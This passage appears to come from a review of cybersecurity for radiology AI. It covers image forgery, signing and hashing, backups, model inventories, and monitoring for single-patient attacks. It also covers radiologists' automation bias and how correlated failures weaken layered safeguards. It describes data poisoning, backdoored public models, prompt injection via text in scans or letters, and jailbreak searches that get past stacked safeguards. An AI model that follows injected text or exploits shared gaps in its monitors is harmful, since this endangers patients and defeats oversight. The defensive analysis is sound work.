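In the 2019 demonstration, images were altered on the network before they reached the archive. Signing them at the scanner would have exposed the change, whereas an archive that signed them on arrival would have given the altered images valid signatures.

None of these safeguards shows that a diagnosis is correct or that the scan belongs to the right patient. They also depend on the recipient asking for proof. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* warns that people could alter their own normal chest X-rays to show signs of disease and use them in insurance claims. A signature would help only if the insurer refused unsigned images.

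### How many hospitals encrypt or sign images

In 2019 a supplier with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its customers did not encrypt images inside the hospital because this was "not common practice". Some archives could not encrypt images at all. A few suppliers offered digital signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use them.

More recent figures cover only systems exposed to the internet. Brüggemann and colleagues reported that 4.6% of the DICOM services they found in October 2025 supported encryption, and about a third of those used a weak form. Exposed systems are probably less well managed than others, and some may be decoys or test servers. When Yaben and colleagues removed decoys and similar noise from their results, the number of apparent DICOM services fell by 39%. The 4.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about encryption inside hospitals,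 which nobody seems to have measured on a large scale.

It also appears that no one has counted how many hospitals sign images. Brüggemann and colleagues state that healthcare facilities do not use DICOM's security features in practice and that much of the software lacks them, so signing is probably still rare.

Hospitals have a reason to be cautious about encryption, because a scanner with an expired certificate may be unable to send a stroke patient's images. Brüggemann and colleagues accept that the benefits of encrypting traffic inside a hospital may not outweigh this risk. Automatic certificate renewal and early warnings of expiry would reduce the risk. Signatures are safer in this respect, because a viewer can still display an image that fails its signature check, with a warning beside it.

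### Paying to learn which images are real

At the 2026 congress in Vienna, Renato Cuocolo described a possible successor to ransomware, according to MedicalExpo e-Magazine. Attackers would insert a few false images into an archive and charge the hospital to identify them. Mirsky and colleagues described the same kind of extortion in 2019, but neither account reports a real case.

If an attacker claims to have altered 100 examinations in an archive of a million, random checks would probably miss them, as with poisoned training images. A sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including even one. Paying the attacker for a list of the altered examinations might not help, because the list could be incomplete. An attacker who had altered nothing could also make the same claim.

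The hospital would be in a much better position if it had stored a hash of each examination on arrival, somewhere the attacker could not change it. A million 32-byte hashes take up only 32 megabytes. Checking a million examinations against them would take about three and a half days if the average examination is 300 megabytes and the system reads a gigabyte a second. Staff could first check the images of patients who were due for treatment.

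Hashes can identify altered examinations, but the hospital needs unaltered backups to restore them. If an attacker altered images six months ago and the hospital keeps backups for only 30 days, every copy may contain the forgery. Original images should not change after acquisition, so the hospital can keep a copy that nobody can overwrite. This would not help if an attacker altered the images before the first hash or backup.

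### Backups and working without AI

A cyberattack can disable far more than the AI. In 2020, one took down the entire network of the University of Vermont Medical Center (*Recovery Mode*, ACR Bulletin, 2021). James Whitfill of the Arizona health system HonorHealth says in *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, 2026) that hospitals may also shut down unaffected systems to protect them, and that investigating the damage can take at least a week. Staff then work backwards through the backups to find one from before the attack.

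A tested backup shortens the outage. Staff can test it by restoring some examinations to a separate computer, opening the images and checking that they match the right patients and reports. A backup that contains every image is still of little use if it lacks the database that links images to patients.

Radiologists can read images on the scanner itself while the archive is down, but Whitfill warns that most scanners automatically delete images when their storage is full. A scanner with 400 gigabytes free that produces 40 gigabytes a day would fill up in ten days. He recommends extra external storage. Departments also need to decide in advance which systems to restore first and how to match reports from the outage with their images.

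Losing only the AI should be easier to manage. The department can sort examinations by the urgency stated on the request and by arrival time, as long as staff know that the AI is off. Switching the AI off for an hour during a planned drill would show whether urgent scans wait longer and whether the hospital could cope without a model it suspected of having a backdoor.

In Vienna, Brendan Kelly recommended a mix of local and cloud systems as the safe default. Time-critical work such as stroke imaging would stay in the hospital, and the cloud would handle training and collaboration. Local systems do not depend on an internet connection, but they may contain old flaws that a cloud provider would have fixed sooner.

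### Finding what a compromised component affects

When researchers find a flaw in a model or software library, a hospital first has to check whether it uses that component. Without good records, it may have to ask every supplier and wait for answers.

Under the 2026 practice parameter from the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM, departments should keep an up-to-date inventory of all deployed AI models. The main documents for each model should include its version, deployment date, intended purpose, test results, monitoring data, manufacturer contacts, and the rules that determine which scans it receives.

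A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product. It would let a hospital find every product that contains the flawed GDCM library, for example, and isolate those products until a fix was available. The list doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the flaw in a particular product, so the manufacturer still has to investigate.

A provenance record shows where a model came from, including its training data, the public model it was built on, and any later training. A bill of materials often omits this information, so a product could have a complete list of software libraries and still contain a public model with a backdoor.

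Suppose researchers discover such a backdoor. The provenance records show which products use the public model, and the inventory shows that one of them has been running at the hospital for 45 days. If it analyses 80 scans a day, staff have 3,600 scans to review, and the logs identify the patients. Staff can switch the model off and first review the scans it classified as normal. Without a recorded deployment date, they might have to review a year's scans.

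Much of this information has to come from suppliers. In Keen's article, Benoît Desjardins, a radiologist in Montreal, advises hospitals to write contracts that require a bill of materials, notice of security breaches and access to the supplier's logs. The logs are especially important for cloud products, because the hospital has no other record of what happened on the supplier's servers.

### Monitoring and an attack on one patient

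Monitoring means checking logs and results for problems while the system is in use. The practice parameter recommends that departments track each model's performance and review adverse events that may be related to AI. Departments may also track how often radiologists reject or change a model's results. Monitoring should reveal when a model has become less accurate after a scanner upgrade. It could also reveal poisoning that affects many patients, especially if the department reports results separately for different groups.

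An attack on one patient is much harder to detect. Suppose a model reads 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 500 show disease, and normally misses 10% of those. It will miss about 50 cases in an average month, but the total will often vary by chance between 37 and 63. If an attacker hides one patient's tumour, the average rises from 50 to 51. The attacker would have to hide disease in about 14 patients in a month before the total looked unusual.

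The hospital therefore has to look for suspicious events as well as changes in the average. For each result, it can record a hash of the image, all the text the model received, the model version, the output, and the account that sent the request. Software could then raise an alert if an image changed after arrival, or if a scan contained lettering that its scanner does not normally add.

It could also compare the AI's result with the radiologist's final report. If they disagreed on 3% of the 10,000 X-rays, staff would have 300 cases to examine each month, too many for a full security investigation of each. But few of these would also have a failed signature or unexpected text, and staff could investigate those first.

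These checks still leave gaps. If the radiologist accepts a false result, there is no disagreement to flag. If the false information arrives in an ordinary referral letter, the image's signature is still valid. The hospital might discover the error only when the patient gets worse. No hospital seems to have trialled monitoring against an attack on a single patient, so it is unclear how many attacks these alerts would catch or how much work they would create.

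Detailed logs also contain patient data. The hospital has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them, or they will become another target for theft.

### A language model in the hospital's own cloud

The 2025 special report in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* describes the privately hosted language model discussed earlier, with its firewall, monitoring and encrypted patient data. RSNA adds that only authorised staff on the healthcare network could use the model, and that the monitoring would check for unauthorised access and attempts to manipulate the model.

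The encryption is homomorphic. A server could, for example, add two encrypted numbers and return an encrypted total without decrypting either one. A language model needs billions of calculations for each word, and these are far slower on encrypted data than on unencrypted data. That could make the method impractical for drafting reports during a busy shift.

Keeping the patient's text encrypted on the server could also conflict with monitoring, because software there could not search the text for prompt injection. The hospital would have to check the text before encryption and the model's answer after decryption, on computers that would also need protection. For a model that already runs inside a hospital's private cloud, stronger access controls might be a better use of the money.

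Private hosting still has clear advantages. Patient data do not go to an outside company, and the hospital decides when to install a new version and what to log. But the hospital has to do the maintenance that a commercial provider would otherwise do.

### Professional guidance and the division of duties

In 2025 the ACR and SIIM endorsed *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that replaces the two organisations' 2019 guidance on the privacy and security of electronic medical information. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the recommendations include encryption, backups, firewalls, disabling unused ports and allowing only approved software to run. The white paper also advises departments to set up response teams that can assess an attack, check the backups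 and work with police and insurers.

Most of this advice applies to any hospital computer. For AI, Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* lists data encryption, supplier compliance and "monitoring for adversarial threats" as ways to reduce the risk.

The 2026 practice parameter deals specifically with imaging AI. SIIM (2026) calls it the first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI responsibly in clinical work. Its security provisions cover encryption, approved networks and devices, multifactor authentication where feasible, and logs of the data that AI tools access. But it never mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples or prompt injection, so a department could follow every provision without testing whether a line of text in a scan changes the draft report.

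The parameter also excludes AI that runs only inside a scanner, such as CT image reconstruction, and AI used only for business tasks such as scheduling. An attacker could use either to harm a patient, so a hospital has good reason to include both in its inventory. The parameter is educational guidance and does not set a legal standard of care.

Each side's duties depend on what it can change. Only the manufacturer can repair its code, and usually only it knows the model's training data, so it should provide the bill of materials and provenance records, support secure connections, and publish fixes promptly. The practice parameter also encourages manufacturers to explain why their software has rejected a scan.

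The hospital controls accounts, network connections, backups and the decision to switch a product off. It also has to install the manufacturer's fixes, but cannot do so if the manufacturer stops producing them. The industry group AdvaMed has warned, according to 24x7, that outdated imaging devices face a higher risk of infections that nobody can resolve. A purchase contract should therefore state how long the manufacturer will support the product.

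The practice parameter makes departments and radiologists ultimately responsible and liable for the care they provide with AI. That is reasonable when a hospital leaves its archive open to the internet, but much harder to justify for a backdoor that only the manufacturer could have found. This is another reason to insist on records and access to logs before buying.

### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

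US and EU privacy laws apply to hospitals whether or not they use AI. Yaben and colleagues argue that an exposed archive without encryption or authentication breaches both the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It applies to marketing applications submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 29 March 2023. A manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, make updates available, and supply a software bill of materials. The section does not mention attacks specific to AI, and products cleared before that date may never have gone through this review.

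Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against poisoned data, compromised pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Much of the AI used in radiology is likely to count as high-risk, because the category includes medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

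These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

Cuocolo expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to require software bills of materials from 2027. But the Act exempts products covered by the EU's medical device regulations, so hospitals may still have to obtain software bills of materials for their imaging AI through contracts.

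## The radiologist as a check on attacked AI

Many of the safeguards described so far end with a radiologist approving the result. This protects a patient from an attacked AI only if the radiologist sees the evidence, can recognise a wrong result, has time to do so, and is free to overrule the AI. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI reliably catch each other's errors. Most of these studies used ordinary AI mistakes or errors that the researchers introduced on purpose. They are still relevant to attacks because a radiologist looking at a wrong result usually cannot tell what caused it.

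### What reaches the radiologist

An attack on a triage model may give the radiologist no visible error to question. Suppose an altered image makes the model rank a head CT with a bleed as routine, which puts 30 scans ahead of it. At five minutes per scan, a radiologist working alone would open it two and a half hours later. They might diagnose the bleed immediately, but the delay would already have harmed the patient. Requiring someone to open every emergency scan within a fixed time, whatever its rank, would limit the delay.

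Some proposals would let AI remove apparently normal examinations from the radiologist's reading list. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimates the effect on breast screening. The examinations removed by the AI included 223 cancers, 141 of which had led radiologists to recall the patient for more tests. Those 141 made up about 0.17% of the removed examinations. With fewer images to read, radiologists might find some of the 66 cancers they had missed in the remaining examinations. If they found between 10% and 70% of them, the net loss would be 95 to 134 cancers. These were ordinary errors rather than the result of an attack, but an attacker who could lower a scan's score could make the AI remove it, and no radiologist would see it.

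Radiologists can overlook something even when it is visible on the screen. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Radiologists looking for disease could plausibly overlook injected lettering too, though the experiment does not show that they would miss a large tumour, because a gorilla has no medical meaning.

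### Wrong marks and missing marks

If hidden text or a tiny pixel change misleads the AI, the disease is still visible to the radiologist. The main obstacle to catching the error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. They saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, and a wrong category is not always a missed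 cancer, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice.

A false mark draws attention to a harmless spot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI product. In half of the scans, the AI had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Without the AI, readers with at most a year of neuroradiology experience were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the marked spot. With the AI, they were certain in only 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way. The AI also raised beginners' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, so telling them to ignore it would not be a good solution.

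A missing AI mark can falsely reassure the reader. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, asked radiologists to read 758 mammograms, 379 of them from women with cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The radiologists detected 307 of the cancers without AI but only 284 with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed. They also wrongly recalled far fewer healthy women, so part of the drop in detection may reflect greater caution about recalling anyone.

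The radiologists dropped their suspicions more readily for subtle distortions of breast tissue than for calcium deposits. An attacker who suppresses the AI's mark on a subtle cancer may therefore be more likely to deceive the radiologist than one who tries to hide an obvious tumour.

Withholding doubtful AI results only partly solves the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test with clinicians in general. On cases where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 63% on their own, 53% with the AI, and 62% when the software withheld uncertain results. But withholding results also increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians took the lack of a warning to mean the patient was healthy.

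Radiologists sometimes reject wrong AI output. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. The count excludes cases in which most of the radiologists accepted an AI error. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised readers' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those figures, the AI would improve average accuracy even if it were wrong half the time, but that would not help a patient whom an attacker had singled out.

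### When the image deceives both

A forged image is the hardest case, because the AI and the radiologist rely on the same false pixels. If both find an inserted tumour, their agreement makes the diagnosis seem more certain.

After the CT experiments of 2019 showed that this could happen, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested it on mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained image generators to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms or remove it from abnormal ones, and altered 363 images that their diagnostic model had classified correctly. The model's diagnosis changed on 251 of them (69.1%): 42 of the 44 with a cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with one added. The model was fairly weak, having detected only 44 of 74 cancers in the original images, so the result is limited evidence about current products.

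Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The radiologist with 14 years of experience recognised the fewest, and one with seven years recognised the most. When the researchers showed them 100 genuine mammograms without telling them that all were genuine, three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% as real.

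Training had mixed results. The radiologists studied 100 original images beside their altered versions, then judged a new set. One reader went from recognising 51% of the altered images to 65%, but became worse at recognising genuine ones. Another improved from 35% to 51%, the least experienced reader fell from 44% to 27%, and the other two barely changed. None of them had to make a diagnosis, so the study does not show how many patients the forgeries would have harmed.

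In a study published in *Radiology* in March, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested more readers, used a widely available image generator and measured whether radiologists became suspicious without a warning. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the 17 radiologists came from 12 centres in six countries. The study used 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, in two sets. One had 154 images of various body parts, including 77 made with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The other had 110 chest X-rays, including 55 from RoentGen, a generator developed at Stanford.

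The radiologists first rated the quality of the 154 images and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said some images were AI-generated. The researchers then told them about the synthetic images and asked them to classify each X-ray as real or generated. Their mean accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

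The difference between the two percentages does not show how much a warning helps, because they measure different things. The 41% is a share of radiologists, and does not show how many synthetic images each of them noticed. The 75% is the average share of X-rays, real and synthetic, that they classified correctly. The 41% is more relevant to daily work, where nobody warns the radiologist, but it may still be too optimistic. Half of the test images were synthetic, whereas an attacker might forge only one scan among thousands.

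Individual accuracy on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92% and had no relation to years of experience, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. On the RoentGen images, the mean was 70%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* covers a separate test with a similar result. Other AI models would not be a dependable replacement. GPT-4o classified 85% of the first set correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro managed only 56%. On the RoentGen set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5%, according to Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*

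The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to JUCM, the Journal of Urgent Care Medicine. In an actual attack, this skill would help the attacker, because a radiologist who reads a forged image competently will reach the diagnosis the attacker intended.

Some synthetic X-rays had overly smooth bones or unusually uniform noise. Hall adds that the researchers expect newer generators may remove such signs. The researchers tested wholly synthetic images, but an attacker targeting a patient would probably alter a small part of a real scan. The 2019 and 2021 experiments are closer to that attack, although they used older software.

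Information from outside the image could expose a forgery. Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier scans and clinical notes could reveal a completely substituted image. A new scan or a biopsy before treatment may also reveal that a tumour was added. But if an attacker has removed a tumour from the image, the report is normal and doctors may see no reason to repeat the scan. Watermarks and signatures, which RSNA lists among recommended solutions, do not depend on a radiologist becoming suspicious.

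### Time and freedom to disagree

Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. In an eight-hour day, this leaves less than five minutes for each report, even if they do no other work. The article also reports that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but clinically important errors in reports.

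AI can save time, but some of the time it saves may previously have gone into checking the images. In the study by Kim and colleagues, AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds per scan. Many readers assumed that the developers had designed the product to miss very little, and were not very worried about aneurysms it might have missed. Giving up the 43 seconds saved would add about 72 minutes of reading per 100 scans. A hospital that counts the full saving as a benefit should not also assume that its radiologists check as carefully as before.

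Radiologists may also feel unable to reject a mark they believe is wrong. Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy about a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. A false mark could therefore lead to an unnecessary scan even after the radiologist has recognised the error. Radiologists probably face less of this pressure when they report a finding that the AI missed.

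### Three kinds of human review

A radiologist can read an image independently, review what the AI has written or marked, or approve an action that an agent proposes. These checks catch different attacks, and "human review" could mean any of them.

| Form of review | Attacks it can catch | Attacks it may miss | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the image before seeing the AI's result | Adversarial examples, backdoors and prompt injection that cause an error visible in the image | Image forgery, a lowered place in the worklist | A full reading of every scan, then a comparison |
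| Reviewing the AI's marks or draft | Obvious false findings, text about the wrong side or patient | Missing findings, plausible false sentences, image forgery | A check of every draft against the images |
| Approving an agent's action | Injected commands to delete a scan, send data out or place an unexpected order | A false medical reason for a routine action | One interruption for each action |

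Independent reading gives the best protection against a misled AI, because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. But a false clinical history in a referral letter could mislead them both. Independent reading also loses most of the time that AI might save, so a department may prefer to reserve it for scans where a missed finding would do the most harm.

A second reader who sees the first reader's result does not necessarily read independently. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed radiologists mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. These second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%), but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings (38%) where the first reader had missed one. They also dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers.

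Second readers in the mammogram study were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a radiologist, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's false alarms. Disclosing whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. But labels may not always help. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. The second readers in the mammogram study had also received a summary of the AI's performance and common errors, which may have helped them.

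Radiologists reviewing a draft report also need to look carefully at the images. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* covers a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI drafts and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and judged that findings were missing in 18.5% and 17.8% of evaluations, respectively. The study did not test attacks, but if AI drafts are normally about as acceptable as radiologists' reports, a false "no abnormality" from an attacked model may not look unusual.

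Approving an agent's actions can create a lot of work. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six agents that wrote to simulated radiology records, using 48 invented cases. With only basic access permissions, 19.4% of attempts led to a serious error, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Adding fixed rules and an AI checker reduced this to 13.2%. These two safeguards blocked 595 actions in 546 attempts, but 404 of the blocked actions (68%) would have been correct. The agents revised blocked actions themselves. If a person had to review each one instead, there would be about one review per attempt, and most would be unnecessary.

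The serious errors all arose when an agent wrote an entry or reported a task as complete, not while it was looking up information. Eminovic and colleagues therefore suggest having a human confirm before an agent closes a task, which would interrupt people less than requiring approval for every step.

The person approving the action also needs more than the agent's summary and its cited source. In some cases, the researchers added a misleading statement to an outside document. They added no commands, so they did not test prompt injection. In the cases with an altered document, 58% of the agents' seriously wrong statements cited it. Someone who checked only the citation would find that it supported the false entry. If an outside letter named the wrong lung, for example, they would have to open the department's own report or the X-ray to notice the mistake.

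## Which layer stops which attack, and how the layers combine

Human review can catch some wrong results, but not a convincing forgery or a scan that waits too long in the queue. Every other safeguard has gaps too, and layering helps only where one safeguard covers another's gap.

The table shows how the four layers named in Vienna act on the main attacks. Human approval is counted as a system-level control. "Prevents" means the layer normally stops the attack before it does harm. "Limits" means it makes the attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. "Detects" means it reveals the attack or, for testing, the weakness behind it. Entries marked T are based on an experiment with that kind of attack, and those marked R are based on reasoning.

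| Attack | Architectural safeguards | Sandboxing | Adversarial testing | System-level controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data or backdoor | Limits: screening removes some bad examples (R) | Does not address: the wrong answer is a permitted output (R) | Detects some: a scanner found 36 of 41 planted backdoors (T) | Limits: inventory and logs show which scans to recheck (R) |
| Malicious code in a model file | Prevents most: a restricted loader blocked all 84 test files (T) | Limits: the code cannot reach passwords or the internet (R) | Detects: a harmless program tries to get out (R) | Limits: network separation slows the spread (R) |
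| Adversarial example | Limits: robust training preserves much of the accuracy (T) | Does not address: the scan is a valid input (R) | Detects: ordinary models fell to about 0% accuracy (T) | Detects: a scanner's signature exposes later changes (R) |
| Image forgery | Does not address: the model reads the false image correctly (R) | Does not address: the scan is a valid input (R) | Detects: testers intercepted scans at one hospital (T) | Detects: a signature or stored hash no longer matches (R) |
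| Prompt injection: false text in a report | Limits: a check against findings cut success from 61% to 7% (T) | Does not address: the false sentence is a permitted output (R) | Detects: adapted attacks broke most of 12 defences (T) | Limits: a radiologist may see the error in the image (R) |
| Prompt injection: an agent's action | Limits: a fixed form cannot carry a command (R) | Limits: unlisted connections fail (R) | Detects: rewritten attacks got past filters that stopped fixed ones (T) | Prevents actions outside the agent's permissions (R) |
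| Privacy extraction | Limits: differential privacy bounds what one record reveals (R) | Does not address: answers have to leave (R) | Detects: testers ask for memorised records (R) | Limits: request limits slow bulk querying (R) |
| Overload | Limits: a cap on answer length reduces the work per request (R) | Limits: memory and time caps protect other programs (R) | Detects: a load test finds the breaking point (R) | Limits: reserved capacity keeps urgent scans moving (R) |
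| Ransomware or stolen password | Does not address: the model is not the target (R) | Limits: contains damage that starts in the AI program (R) | Detects: testers collected staff passwords at one hospital (T) | Limits: multifactor login, separation and backups (R) |

Only nine of the 36 entries rest on experiments, and none of the nine is in the columns for sandboxing or system-level controls. Those layers aren't necessarily weak, because some of their protection can be established without a trial. For example, an agent without permission to delete scans cannot delete them, as long as the software enforces the permission. But evidence is missing on how often hospitals configure these controls correctly and keep them that way.

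Prompt injection has two rows because permissions can stop it from triggering a forbidden action but not from putting a false sentence in a report. Similarly, sandboxing does not address five of the nine attacks because each does its harm through an input or output that the hospital wants.

Using digital signatures against adversarial examples may be the least obvious of these defences. A signature check fails after any change to the signed pixels, even the invisible changes that researchers usually treat as a problem for the model's designers. For images from the hospital's own scanners, signing doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy and could expose changes that robust training would miss. It doesn't protect unsigned scans from other clinics.

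### The arithmetic of shared failure

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for layered defences on the grounds that, if the layers fail independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now let 5% of attacks be of a kind that all three layers miss, and keep each layer's overall miss rate at 10%. Each layer then misses those 5 attacks in every 100, plus another 5 among the remaining 95, which is 5.3% of them. The share that gets past all three is

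0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 50 times the first answer. Tests of each layer on its own would show 10% in both situations and could not tell them apart.

A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the combined miss rate at about 5%. A different layer that caught four-fifths of the attacks that exploit that weakness would cut the rate to about 1%, even if it missed half of all other attacks. That layer would look poor if tested alone, because it would miss 48.5% of attacks.

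These figures also assume that attacks arrive in fixed proportions. An attacker who knows the shared weakness will send only attacks that exploit it, and all of them will get through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers and compares them to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. Unlike a virus, however, an attacker can deliberately look for gaps in the protection. The report adds that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents.

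### What researchers have measured

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses correlated failure using the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes that may line up with the holes in other slices. Two 2026 studies measured how much the weaknesses of AI safeguards overlap, but neither used medical data.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The safeguards were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges. They were supposed to block 560 of the 1,119 labelled actions.

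Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The fixed rules alone missed more than either judge, at 13.4%. Combined with one of these judges, though, they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

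n = ln(share missed by all layers) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Under a stricter count, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four were worth 1.65, and the rules plus one judge 1.9 to 2.1. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth about 1.3, so using another company's model made little difference.

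A second AI checker is still worth having if it halves the misses. But a hospital that already has one would probably gain more from a simple rule, such as blocking any action on a patient whose case isn't open.

The rules have to fit the task. They missed 52.9% of cloud-computing actions, which they weren't written to cover. Adding cloud rules lowered the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that groups of three judges had let through. On commands collected by another team, the rules and judges overlapped more. Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors on the main data, but did not establish that they were independent. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

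One judge often flagged actions for human review instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a flag counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it does not. The choice of count reversed five of the study's conclusions. The stricter count matters for hospitals because an alert that nobody in the radiology department reads at night should count as a miss.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old language model, and searched for wording that would make it comply with 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, provided most of the protection. On its own it let through 3% of requests, and all seven together let through 2%, a difference too small to mean much.

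Without that model, the other six safeguards together let through 57.3% of the requests. The best of the six let through 64.7% alone, so adding the other five reduced the share by 7.4 percentage points. The expected figure, based on testing each safeguard separately, was 47.3%, the share of requests that got past every one of the six individually. Such estimates can be wrong partly because one safeguard may change the text that the next one receives. When the researchers switched to a different attack, the strongest safeguard let through 19% instead of 3%.

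The study also gives the exact formula for two layers that examine the same input:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.43, the median for Yang's pairs of judges, the probability that both miss is 4.9%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

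### Weaknesses that radiology layers share

Tests of medical multi-agent systems showed that several models can all make the same mistake when they read the same false passage. Medical training does not prevent this. When Sakib and colleagues ran MDAgents on MedGemma, a model trained further on medical data, the false passages misled the system in 53.7% of 100 examination cases. Agents with separate roles can also seem independent even when they run on the same model. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) describes a simulated clinic whose patient, doctor and specialist all run on GPT-4.1.

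One safeguard may depend on another's output. In the combined defence tested with *MPIB*, the software that cleans documents sets its strictness using labels from the software that screens the user's question. If the screening software labels an attack as harmless, the cleaning may not be strict enough, so the two should not count as independent layers.

A vendor may supply both the model that drafts reports and the monitor that checks them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model is likely to overlook the same flaws when it tests a program as when it writes one. By the same reasoning, a monitor built on the drafting model could accept that model's usual errors. A compromised update from the vendor could also reach both. Buying the monitor from another vendor would protect against the bad update, but Yang's results suggest it will not help much with shared errors if the monitor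 is also a language model reading the same text.

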